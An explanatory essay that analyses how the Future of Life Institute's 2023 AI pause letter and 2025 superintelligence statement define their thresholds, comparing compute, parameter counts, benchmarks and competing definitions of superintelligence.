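# What an AI pause would cover: "more powerful than GPT-4" and "superintelligence" as thresholds

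## The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement: what each asks to stop

An AI pause is a halt to some part of AI development, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Two of the best-known proposals come from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the language model OpenAI had released that month. In October 2025, it published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, roughly meaning AI that outperforms all humans at nearly all mental work. The letter defines its limit by comparison with an existing model, while the statement uses a level of ability. Under either proposal, developers would need to know which systems are over the limit and exactly what nobody may do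 with them in order to comply, and governments would need to know the same to enforce the pause.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, calls on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months the training of ...". It asks for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs cannot arrange a pause quickly. The letter contains no method of verification, as Fortune (2023) pointed out on 29 March.

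The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted labs and outside experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols for the design of advanced AI, strict enough to make any system that follows them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers would meanwhile build up regulators, audits, liability rules and a way to track large pools of computing power. Nine days after the letter's date, FLI conceded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that this wider programme would take longer than six months.

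In the letter, FLI asked only for a step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", not for "a pause on AI development in general". Labs could keep refining their existing systems, and FLI wanted research to turn to making those systems more accurate, safer and easier to interpret. In its FAQ, FLI added that products already on the market could stay in use and that the demand concerned "a very small pool of actors". It also rephrased the demand there as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which need not mean the same as "more powerful".

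Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected in April 2023 that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. An early draft had said that GPT-5 was in training, but Altman said that OpenAI was not training it and would not for some time. The company was instead building "other things on top of GPT-4", which he thought raised safety issues that the letter left out. His objection has some merit, because OpenAI had announced plugins in March that would extend what GPT-4 could do, and a stop on training bigger successors would not have affected them.

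More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023, and *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) put the number above 30,000 a year after publication. In 2026 the letter's web page showed 31,810. Early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom FLI had consulted on the text, as well as Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was itself building generative models, also signed. Some early signatures were fake because the text had leaked before its embargo ended, and pranksters or opponents added people who had never agreed to sign.

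### The statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the project also has "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify how to test whether either condition has been met or who would decide.

The 2025 statement's demand does not define superintelligence. The only description is in the paragraph above it, headed "Context", where FLI notes that many leading companies aim to build AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Strictly, this describes what companies want, but most readers will apply it to the demand as well, as FLI surely intended. FLI's wording varied even at the launch. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and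 Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; FLI's website now dates it to March 2026) uses "most cognitive tasks" instead of "essentially all" and omits "significantly", which sets a lower bar.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the statement on 22 October 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reported more than 1,000 signatories that morning. There were over 15,000 by the evening and nearly 65,000 by the time of FLI's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. FLI's own pages give different later totals. The statement's site shows an undated 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while a box on FLI's main site gave 134,015 in 2026. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed again, and this time the list also included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey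 Hinton, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

FLI drafted neither text as a rule that an inspector could apply. The declared aim of the 2025 statement is to create "common knowledge" of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that the main goal of the 2023 letter had been to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown, and that he never expected an immediate pause. These aims explain the loose wording, but they don't help anyone who later wants to turn either text into a law. Campaigners are still making the superintelligence demand, at least. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats it but requires scientists to agree that development "can be done safely", where the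 2025 text has "will be done". The new condition is easier to meet, because scientists can agree that safe development is possible without agreeing that developers will achieve it.

### Training, compute and benchmarks

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make "Paris" slightly more likely. *Post-training* is everything after that, such as fine-tuning on examples of good answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the program strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. If you type an exam question into a model that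 has only been pretrained, it may well continue with a second question, because exam papers list one question after another, whereas a post-trained model answers the question you typed.

The distinction matters for the letter because "training" can mean pretraining alone or pretraining and post-training together, and FLI did not specify which it meant. In WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company had spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety and alignment after training the model. In that usage, training ends before post-training begins. If a lab had finished pretraining a model more powerful than GPT-4 the day before the pause began, it could have spent all six months on post-training without breaking the letter's terms as Wong used the word. Under the broader meaning, it would have had to stop at once.

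*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers often estimate the total as six operations per parameter for each token of training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a small model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text, that gives

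6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about three and a half days for this. The FLOP count measures the total computation, so splitting the work across a hundred chips reduces the time but not the count. In the FAQ, the Future of Life Institute called training compute a good proxy for a model's power and suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold.

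A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what comes out of training. If one model solves 120 of a benchmark's 200 maths problems and another solves 150, they score 60% and 75%. Once both models solve nearly all 200, their scores no longer show a clear difference between them. The research group Epoch AI addresses this by combining many benchmarks, easy and hard, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch fixed the scale by setting one 2024 model at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the gaps between scores are meaningful. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-3.5 has about 119 points, the original GPT-4 about 126, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, about 154. The second gap is about four times the first. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-4 is wide, from 115 to 133, but even the top of that range is far below Gemini 3 Pro's score.

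No lab paused in response to the 2023 letter. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described the work as "still charging ahead", and by the letter's first anniversary Aguirre, FLI's executive director, thought the companies had if anything sped up. Present models are far beyond GPT-4. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places two models at the top of Epoch's index, and both also surpass Gemini 3 Pro.

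### Which systems, which acts, until when

Turning a call for a pause into a rule requires deciding which systems it covers, which acts it forbids and how long it lasts. People tend to argue about the systems and forget the acts, which can matter just as much. A developer can train a new model, modify an old one, use a model inside the company, release it to customers, or do research that leads to better training methods. A pause might forbid any one of these and allow the others.

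| Question | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Those "more powerful than GPT-4"; no measure of power | "Superintelligence"; description only in the context paragraph |
| Training | Stops above the line; unclear whether this includes post-training | Stops if it counts as developing superintelligence |
| Modifying existing models | May continue; no provision for a modified model that passes GPT-4 | No provision |
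| Internal use and release | Products already on the market may stay; no provision for finished but unreleased models | No provision |
| Research | May continue, with a turn towards safety and reliability | Unclear whether "development" includes it |
| Until when? | At least 6 months; no condition for ending | Until scientific consensus and public buy-in; no date |

The letter's central sentence covers only training. If a lab already has a finished but unreleased model stronger than GPT-4 when the pause begins, then on a plain reading the lab may use the model in-house or sell it to millions of people. That seems an odd result for a letter that warns of machines flooding "our information channels with propaganda and untruth". A defender could reply that FLI was aiming at the next generation of models, and that stopping training is the surest way to stop everything that comes after it, but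 this applies only to models that haven't been trained yet.

The 2025 statement has the opposite problem, because "development" is a broad word that readers have interpreted to suit very different policies. The blogger thezvi, who signed, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he reads it as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence, which would leave ordinary AI work alone for now. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes, could not see how existing research would proceed if superintelligence had to wait for proof of safety. Although the statement uses the word "prohibition", Russell, another signatory, told FLI for the press release that the proposal was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

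Tegmark told Ball that people can rightly demand a rule before they can define its terms, as campaigners did when they called for a ban on child labour without first settling what counted as a child or as labour. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Both points seem right. The analogy is a fair defence of signing a statement of principle, but it is less helpful for writing a statute. Lawmakers could define "child" by age and check it against a birth certificate, whereas neither "more powerful than GPT-4" nor "superintelligence" comes with a comparable number.

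## "More powerful than GPT-4": a limit set by comparison with one model

A *relative threshold* is a limit set by comparison with a named existing model. To state one exactly, a drafter picks a reference model R and a measure m that gives every model a number, then forbids training any model x with m(x) > m(R). In its 2023 letter, FLI used GPT-4 as R but did not specify m. Most of the problems with this threshold come from the missing measure, although R is also less definite than it looks.

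### Four readings of "powerful"

A model could be "more powerful than GPT-4" because it has more parameters, was trained with more compute, scores higher on tests, or can do more dangerous things. In early 2023 these mostly rose together. In *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, Kahn (2023) noted that FLI had not defined "power", but that capability had tended to increase with a model's size and the number of chips needed to train it. As long as that holds, a rule based on any of the four measures would cover roughly the same models.

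Ranking models by training compute can give a different order from ranking them by size. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes ten times as much compute as one with a trillion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. A model can also be dangerous without ranking high on either measure. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, mentions a commercially available drug-discovery model that could instead produce over 40,000 toxic agents, including the nerve agent VX, in about six hours. Such a model is far smaller than GPT-4 and could not pass a bar exam, but it may well exceed the limit if "powerful" means dangerous.

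The Future of Life Institute (FLI) switched between different readings of the limit. Its FAQ moves from "larger than GPT-4" to training compute, and its newsletter of the same day refers to "large", "powerful" and "even larger" models. These are different rules, so the choice of wording affects which models are allowed. A ban on models "larger than GPT-4" would let a lab train a smaller model that beats GPT-4 at everything, but would forbid a larger model that is worse at everything.

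Outsiders could not have applied a rule based on size or compute, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives neither figure, citing competition and safety. Akhil remarked on the missing details in the newsletter that promoted the pause. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) inferred from a scaling graph in OpenAI's report that GPT-4 had on the order of 17 trillion parameters, while a later table from Epoch AI lists 1.8 trillion. A model with five trillion parameters would have been well under the limit if the first guess was right and well over it if Epoch AI's was. OpenAI did plan to share more details with selected third parties, so an auditor might have applied the rule in private, but FLI had asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable".

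For someone outside OpenAI, the most workable way to read "more powerful" was as higher test scores, because GPT-4's scores were public. OpenAI reported 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and 67.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Anyone with access to the model could also test it further.

The campaign group PauseAI later tried to combine several readings. Its October 2024 proposal (PauseAI, 2024) counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10¹² parameters, or took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or has capabilities "expected to exceed GPT-4". Joining the conditions with "or" covers some models that a single condition would miss, but the last condition still relies on an undefined comparison with GPT-4. And if Epoch's figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is right, GPT-4 itself meets the first condition. By February 2025, PauseAI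 (2025) had dropped GPT-4's name and replaced the last condition with an expected MMLU score above 86%, which is GPT-4's own score, rounded down.

### Why test scores do not rank every pair of models

If "powerful" means good at tests, GPT-4's power varied widely from one test to another. It scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam but below the 5th in Codeforces programming contests. On the AMC 10, an American school mathematics competition, OpenAI reported 30 points out of 150 for GPT-4 and 36 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Taken literally, these scores make GPT-3.5 the more powerful model in that subject, though the gap is worth a single question and is surely noise.

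Nobody could reasonably dispute that model A is better than model B if A does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. In that case, A *dominates* B. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) gives a short proof that dominance is a strict partial order. No model dominates itself, and if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. The order is partial because some pairs of models may have no order, since each does better on some test.

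A model can be better than GPT-4 on one measure and worse on another. In Epoch AI's table, QwQ-32B-Preview, a small model that Alibaba released in November 2024, scores 56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 31%. But on Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, QwQ has a rating of 1,169 and GPT-4 has 1,275. That gap means voters would prefer GPT-4's answer about 65% of the time. Without a rule for weighing one measure against the other, we can't say whether QwQ is "more powerful than GPT-4".

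Newer models show the same pattern. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and GPT-5 on 30 tasks of rising difficulty. The overall scores of Google's Gemma 4 26B and GPT-5 were only 0.4 percentage points apart, but Gemma was better on the tasks that needed no tools, and GPT-5 was better at long plans with constraints that applied throughout.

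An invented example shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose three labs want to train models A, B and C, and we already know how each would score on three tests. Compute is given in multiples of GPT-4's.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Writing | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 1 |
| A | 55 | 65 | 75 | 65 | 0.2 |
| B | 90 | 58 | 50 | 66 | 0.5 |
| C | 45 | 55 | 74 | 58 | 3 |

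A is a small modern model that is slightly better than GPT-4 at everything. B is a coding specialist, and C is a big, badly trained model that happens to write well. Four natural rules forbid four different sets:

| A model is over the line if it ... | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| beats GPT-4 on any test | A, B, C |
| beats GPT-4 on all tests | A |
| beats GPT-4's average | A, B |
| uses more compute than GPT-4 | C |

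The compute rule allows A, the only model that dominates GPT-4, but forbids C, the only one with a lower average than GPT-4. The any-test rule would have covered even GPT-3.5, which scored higher than GPT-4 on the AMC 10. A lab training A could easily avoid the all-tests rule by leaving the model's writing slightly worse than GPT-4's.

If the comparison uses average scores, whoever picks the tests and weights decides which labs must stop. For example, if writing counts double, GPT-4's average becomes 62.5 and B's becomes 62, so B becomes legal although neither model has changed.

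A better formula can't remove the problem entirely. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) surveys attempts to treat each test as a voter who ranks the models. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections shows that with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings into one can meet three modest conditions together: respect unanimous preferences, order any two candidates only by how the voters order those two, and not simply copy one voter. The theorem doesn't apply to an average of scores, because an average uses more than rankings. But averaging assumes that ten points in coding are worth ten points in writing, and facts about the models can't establish whether they are.

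### Hard cases

Small models that outperform GPT-4 are now common. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from August 2025, scores 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with GPT-4's 31%, and 1,330 on Arena, compared with 1,275. It has about 22 billion parameters, roughly one-eightieth of Epoch's figure for GPT-4, and runs on a single gaming graphics card. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an even smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, which has 2.3 billion effective parameters (about 5 billion in all). A compressed version takes up 0.8 gigabytes, small enough for a phone. Gemma 4 E2B scores 43.4% on GPQA Diamond and has a Codeforces rating of 633, compared with 392 for GPT-4.

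These comparisons need some care. GPT-4's 31% on GPQA Diamond is easy to beat, since guessing gets about 25%. Google also tested Gemma in a mode where it reasons at length before answering, while OpenAI's Codeforces figure comes from its own simulated contests in 2023. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Still, gpt-oss-20B also wins on Arena, where the questions aren't known in advance, and its lead on GPQA is far too large for guessing to explain. It would exceed a limit based on test scores, even though it is far too small to count as "larger than GPT-4".

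It is harder to tell whether the limit covers an old model that is improved after training. FLI asked labs to make existing systems "more accurate" during the pause, but a more accurate GPT-4 would score higher than GPT-4, so if "more powerful" means higher test scores, the letter recommends work that its own limit rules out. This may have looked harmless in 2023. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after post-training with human feedback, and concluded that its exam skills came mostly from pretraining. Post-training can now raise scores much more. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on text from DeepSeek's own reasoning model, and the model's GPQA score rose from 47% to 62% in the table from Epoch AI. A pause that covered only pretraining would have allowed this fine-tuning.

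A usable rule would have to name a version of GPT-4 and a date, because OpenAI has sold several versions of differing ability under that name. The one from June 2023 scores 31% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch's table, and a preview from November 2023 scores 42% and gains 39 points on Arena. According to thezvi, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the final model was also substantially more capable than the version that an outside group, ARC, had tested for dangerous abilities before release.

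If beating GPT-4 on any one test makes a system more powerful, the threshold covers specialised systems that nobody wanted to pause. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension with some arithmetic, OpenAI reported 80.9 for GPT-4 and 88.4 for QDGAT, an earlier system trained specifically for that benchmark. By that standard, QDGAT was already more powerful than GPT-4 when FLI published the letter, and so was any decent chess program. An exemption for "narrow" AI would exclude these systems, but PauseAI expects strong incentives to stretch the term, so it left "narrow" undefined and relied on its numerical conditions. That was probably wise, since a developer could otherwise describe an excellent general-purpose programming system as a narrow coding tool.

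Better tools can raise a model's performance without further training. On HLE, an exam of very hard expert questions, Gemma 4 26B's score rises from 8.7% to 17.2% when it can search the web, according to Google DeepMind. GPT-4 with a search engine, a code interpreter and a good control program could likewise have outdone plain GPT-4 by a wide margin, and the letter would have permitted this because it involves no training. thezvi thought that if GPT-4 was dangerous, the danger would come from such additions. Tools also make the reference point ambiguous, since a limit set at GPT-4 with tools is higher than one set at GPT-4 alone.

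Finally, a lab may not know how able a model will be until training ends, yet a ban on training has to apply before then. The GPT-4 project is the best evidence on how far a lab can see ahead. Shortly after the run began, OpenAI predicted its final loss, meaning its average error in predicting text. To do this, the company trained a series of small models, the largest with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

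L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is compute, L is the loss and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. The prediction was accurate. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on most of HumanEval and did nearly as well, though GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group of problems.

Other abilities changed less predictably. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise given what the gambler knew at the time, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who refused to sign the letter because he thought it too weak, argued more broadly in TIME that the key thresholds may not be obvious and that nobody can calculate in advance what will happen and when.

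A rule can judge a training run by its inputs, by an honest forecast of the model's ability, or by the result. Inputs are known beforehand but may be a poor guide to ability. If the rule relies on a forecast, as PauseAI's "expected to exceed" does, a developer could avoid it by predicting low ability. A rule based on results covers the right models, but only after they have been trained.

### The objections of 2023

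Altman's complaint about missing technical nuance was partly about these cases, since the letter did not cover OpenAI's work on top of GPT-4. Gizmodo reported that he also called the letter "sort of silly" for assuming in an early draft that GPT-5 was in training. Finxter's *Why OpenAI Says 'Not Yet' to GPT-5* pointed out that his denial that GPT-5 was in training reveals less than it seems to, because version numbers are a poor measure of progress. Both have a point, since a company can truthfully say it is not training GPT-5 while GPT-4 becomes steadily more capable.

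Kahn reported that Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and argued that there was no realistic way to implement it without governments. Ng did not want governments to implement it either. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought the real danger lay in existing models like GPT-4, which companies were connecting to the internet through plugins and whose mistakes could cost people money or injure them. If he was right, even a precisely defined limit above GPT-4 would have missed that danger.

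thezvi gave the best defence of the rough line. By his count, at most four places in the world could train anything above GPT-4 within six months, and the idea was for those four to agree not to. A vague line causes trouble when many actors work close to it and some are looking for loopholes. Four willing labs, each of which knows that its next big run is meant to beat GPT-4, don't need a formula. He also defended the choice of training as the thing to stop. A large run is slow and expensive and needs a lot of specialised equipment, whereas there is little hope of controlling what people build on a model that already exists. He expected the pause to have little direct effect and valued it mainly as practice in coordination.

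I find this defence convincing for the pause that FLI actually asked for.

The pause was to be short and voluntary, and it concerned a handful of labs. The defence is weaker against Altman's objection, because the leading lab was working on top of GPT-4, and that work was clearly outside the limit rather than a borderline case. The defence also depends on the number of capable labs staying small.

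### A GPT-4 line in 2026

That number is no longer small. Epoch AI's table lists two dozen models from 2025 that fit on one gaming graphics card and have a GPQA Diamond score. The lowest score is 38%, compared with GPT-4's 31%. The models come from more than ten developers, including Xiaomi, LG and a university group. If "more powerful" means scoring higher on tests, a limit fixed at GPT-4 would now forbid training almost any competitive language model, even those that run on a phone, and FLI could no longer describe the pool of actors as very small.

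If "more powerful" means larger, the same limit would forbid little. The leading open-weight models that Google DeepMind lists from Arena in June 2026 include GLM 5.1 with 744 billion parameters, Kimi K2.6 with a trillion and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion. All are smaller than GPT-4 if Epoch's figure of 1.8 trillion is right, so a ban on models larger than GPT-4 would let their developers train them again. Better training methods have made these readings diverge, so two people who both support a pause at GPT-4 may now want almost opposite rules.

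Replacing "GPT-4" with "the best current model" would make the limit change often, and a campaign that named today's leader could find its letter out of date before it had finished collecting signatures. In March 2023 the two phrases referred to the same system, and GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). No model since has led for even four months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

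There may also be no single best model. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), different models lead at different stages of a cybersecurity benchmark, so the researchers chose not to combine the stages into one overall score. If a lab has a stronger model that it has not released, only that lab knows where the limit is.

A drafter would also have to choose between freezing the reference on the day the pause begins and letting it move as better models appear. The choice makes no difference while everyone complies, since nobody trains a better model. Once someone breaks the pause or stays outside it, a moving reference rises to the new model's level and everyone else may follow. That keeps compliant labs from falling behind, but it also means that one breach loosens the rule for all. *Beyond Leaderboards* notes that approximate ties need not carry over: A may be indistinguishable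 from B, and B from C, while C is measurably better than A. With a moving reference, a lab could therefore keep improving its models in such small steps without ever training one that is clearly better than the last, whereas with a frozen reference the combined gain would eventually put it over the limit.

Even a limit fixed at the level of the best current model would stop only the leading developers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Developers of open-weight models could keep training until they caught up. This would be acceptable to people who fear abilities that no AI has yet had, because no such abilities would appear. But people who fear misuse would object, because anyone could then download abilities that only a few companies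 controlled when the pause began.

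## "Superintelligence" as a level of ability

A *capability-level threshold* is a limit set at a described level of ability. It doesn't refer to a particular model, so it doesn't go out of date when a better one appears, as the GPT-4 threshold did. But what it covers depends entirely on the description. The 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

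### The description, word by word

Written as a condition, the phrase has four blanks. Let s(x, t) be the score of a system x on a task t, and s(h, t) the score of a human h. Then x is a superintelligence if, on at least a share p of the tasks in a set T,

s(x, t) > s(h, t) + d for every human h.

"Significantly" refers to the margin d, "all humans" to the people who count as h, "essentially all" to the share p, and "cognitive" to the set T. FLI did not specify any of the four.

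Most readers will take "significantly" to mean "by a lot". In statistics, a lead is significant if chance is unlikely to explain it, however small it is. A chess program that took 51% of the points in a million games against the world champion would pass that test despite being only slightly stronger. The everyday meaning causes trouble wherever humans are already close to perfect. If the best doctors diagnose 98% of a set of test cases correctly, a flawless system beats them by only two percentage points, and any larger lead would have to be in speed, price or harder cases. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) accepts speed as one way to qualify. By that standard, an AI that drafts contracts exactly as well as the best lawyer, but in four seconds, is well ahead of the lawyer, though the two would be level if only quality counted.

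The condition above compares the system with the best human at each task. "All humans" could also mean that the system beats each person, taken individually, at nearly every task, which is far easier. If a different person is the world's best at each of 100 tasks, an AI could come a close second to that specialist on every task and beat everyone else. It would outperform each specialist on 99 of the 100 tasks, which is surely "essentially all", yet it would not outperform all humans at any task. Existing models are much nearer to meeting the easier condition. Aguirre noted in March 2025 that recent models scored around 90% on MMLU, about the level of an expert in each subject, and that no single person could plausibly do that in every subject.

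People also work in groups, so a system could outperform every living mathematician individually and still lose to a thousand of them working together for ten years. Aguirre's definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform "collective human expertise", which is much harder than outperforming any individual.

A drafter might define "essentially all" as 95% of tasks, but there is no natural way to count tasks. A system that can do only mathematics would qualify if a list of 1,000 tasks included 960 branches of mathematics, but would score 0.1% if the list counted mathematics as one task. It also matters which 5% the system can't do. Aguirre points out that a job with 20 steps needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). An AI could therefore excel at every short task and still fail at long projects, which matter most to someone who fears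 an AI that plans a takeover. FLI's press release uses "most" instead of "essentially all", which would allow a threshold of just over half.

"Cognitive" leaves out lifting and running, so an AI without a body can qualify. It is less clear whether the word covers surgery or nursing. Aguirre's rule of thumb for a slightly lower level of AI is any job that people do mainly by computer or over the phone. Jeffrey Ladish, a signatory whom thezvi quotes, understands the phrase to mean AI that can out-think humans at persuasion, hacking, research and politics, not just maths and coding. These abilities make superintelligence frightening, but they are also the hardest to score because fields such as politics have no set of correct answers to mark against.

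### Bostrom, DeepMind's levels and Aguirre

FLI's phrase closely follows the definition given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word common. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He noted that a chess program doesn't qualify, because it is good only at chess. He wrote that a superintelligence could think as humans do but much faster, consist of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything in existence, or be qualitatively smarter than humans.

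Dean Ball thinks this concept was useful for thinking about distant systems but is too imprecise for writing laws. He said this later in 2025 in a debate with FLI's president, Max Tegmark, which Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball used an analogy from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which "We're driving to Chicago" is a good enough description at the start of a journey, but once near the city, the driver needs a street address.

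*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by comparing their performance with that of skilled adults. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most mental work. "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The paper also separates narrow systems from general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow, while a superintelligence is both superhuman and general. A legislator could set the threshold at any of these levels, which is a real advantage over leaving "superintelligence" undefined.

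Aguirre thinks AI is dangerous when it combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. AI with only one or two of these can be very useful, and he wants companies to build more of it. His "full AGI" has all three at the level of top human experts, and superintelligence goes beyond that.

| Definition | Compared with | Required lead | Range of tasks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
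| 2025 statement | All humans | Significant | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Not mentioned |
| Bostrom | Humans | Great | Virtually all domains of interest | Not mentioned |
| *Levels of AGI*, top level | All humans | Any | Most non-physical tasks | Graded separately |
| Aguirre, full AGI | Top human experts | None; equality is enough | Roughly all intellectual tasks | Required |
| Aguirre, superintelligence | Collective human expertise | Far ahead | All domains | Builds on full AGI |

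The last column matters in practice. An AI that knows better than anyone what to do in every situation, but only answers questions, fits the 2025 description, while Aguirre would put it outside the most dangerous zone. That exemption may matter little, because a developer can turn a model that answers questions into one that acts by adding a control program. Aguirre gave a 90% chance that human-level agency would come from combining existing models with techniques researchers already had.

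Aguirre, FLI's executive director, proposes a ban that also starts at a lower level of ability than the one in FLI's 2025 statement. He wants to ban full AGI as well as superintelligence, partly through numerical caps on computing power. Read literally, the statement allows AGI that falls short of superintelligence.

### Superhuman in one subject

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how closely one can estimate the number of primes up to a given size, and it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, after several independently written checking programs had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified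 it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

It is harder to say who outperformed whom. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He admits that he has not yet mastered much of the mathematics in his own proof. Earlier in 2026, a staff member had challenged Claude to tackle the hypothesis, and Claude failed. But according to Anthropic, it did raise the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, further than any mathematician had got. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a human rival, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, though he says it is far from ready.

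Even a later Claude that beat every mathematician at everything in mathematics would not be a superintelligence by FLI's description, and Bostrom would treat it like the chess program. Whether that is right depends on how far its ability extends beyond mathematics. Williams says the proof may show that AI is terrifyingly close to superintelligence, or the ability behind it may not extend far beyond maths and coding, so that the same models struggle to plan a wedding.

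Eliezer Yudkowsky leans strongly towards the first. In a post reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. If so, a limit that applies only once AI is superior at essentially all tasks does not account for the one ability that could lead to the others.

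Ball worries about the opposite mistake, that a statute would ban a system that is probably safe and very useful. In Shapira's debate he described such a system, which he expected by about 2030. It has largely solved mathematics, speeds up AI research and beats everyone at law and coding. It is unclear whether FLI's phrase covers this system, because those four fields are far from all cognitive tasks but include much of what people pay experts to do.

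### Teams, tools and near misses

An AI developer can run thousands of copies of one model. Each copy might be no better than a competent engineer, but 10,000 working together might design a new chip in a week. Bostrom's definition allows for a superintelligence made of many parts, but it is unclear whether "AI" in FLI's phrase means the model or all the copies working together. If it means the copies together, a customer who rents enough chips to run 10,000 of them has built the prohibited system, and the developer who trained the model may have done nothing wrong. A large team of AIs should be compared with a large team of people, since a company with 10,000 human engineers outperforms any single engineer too.

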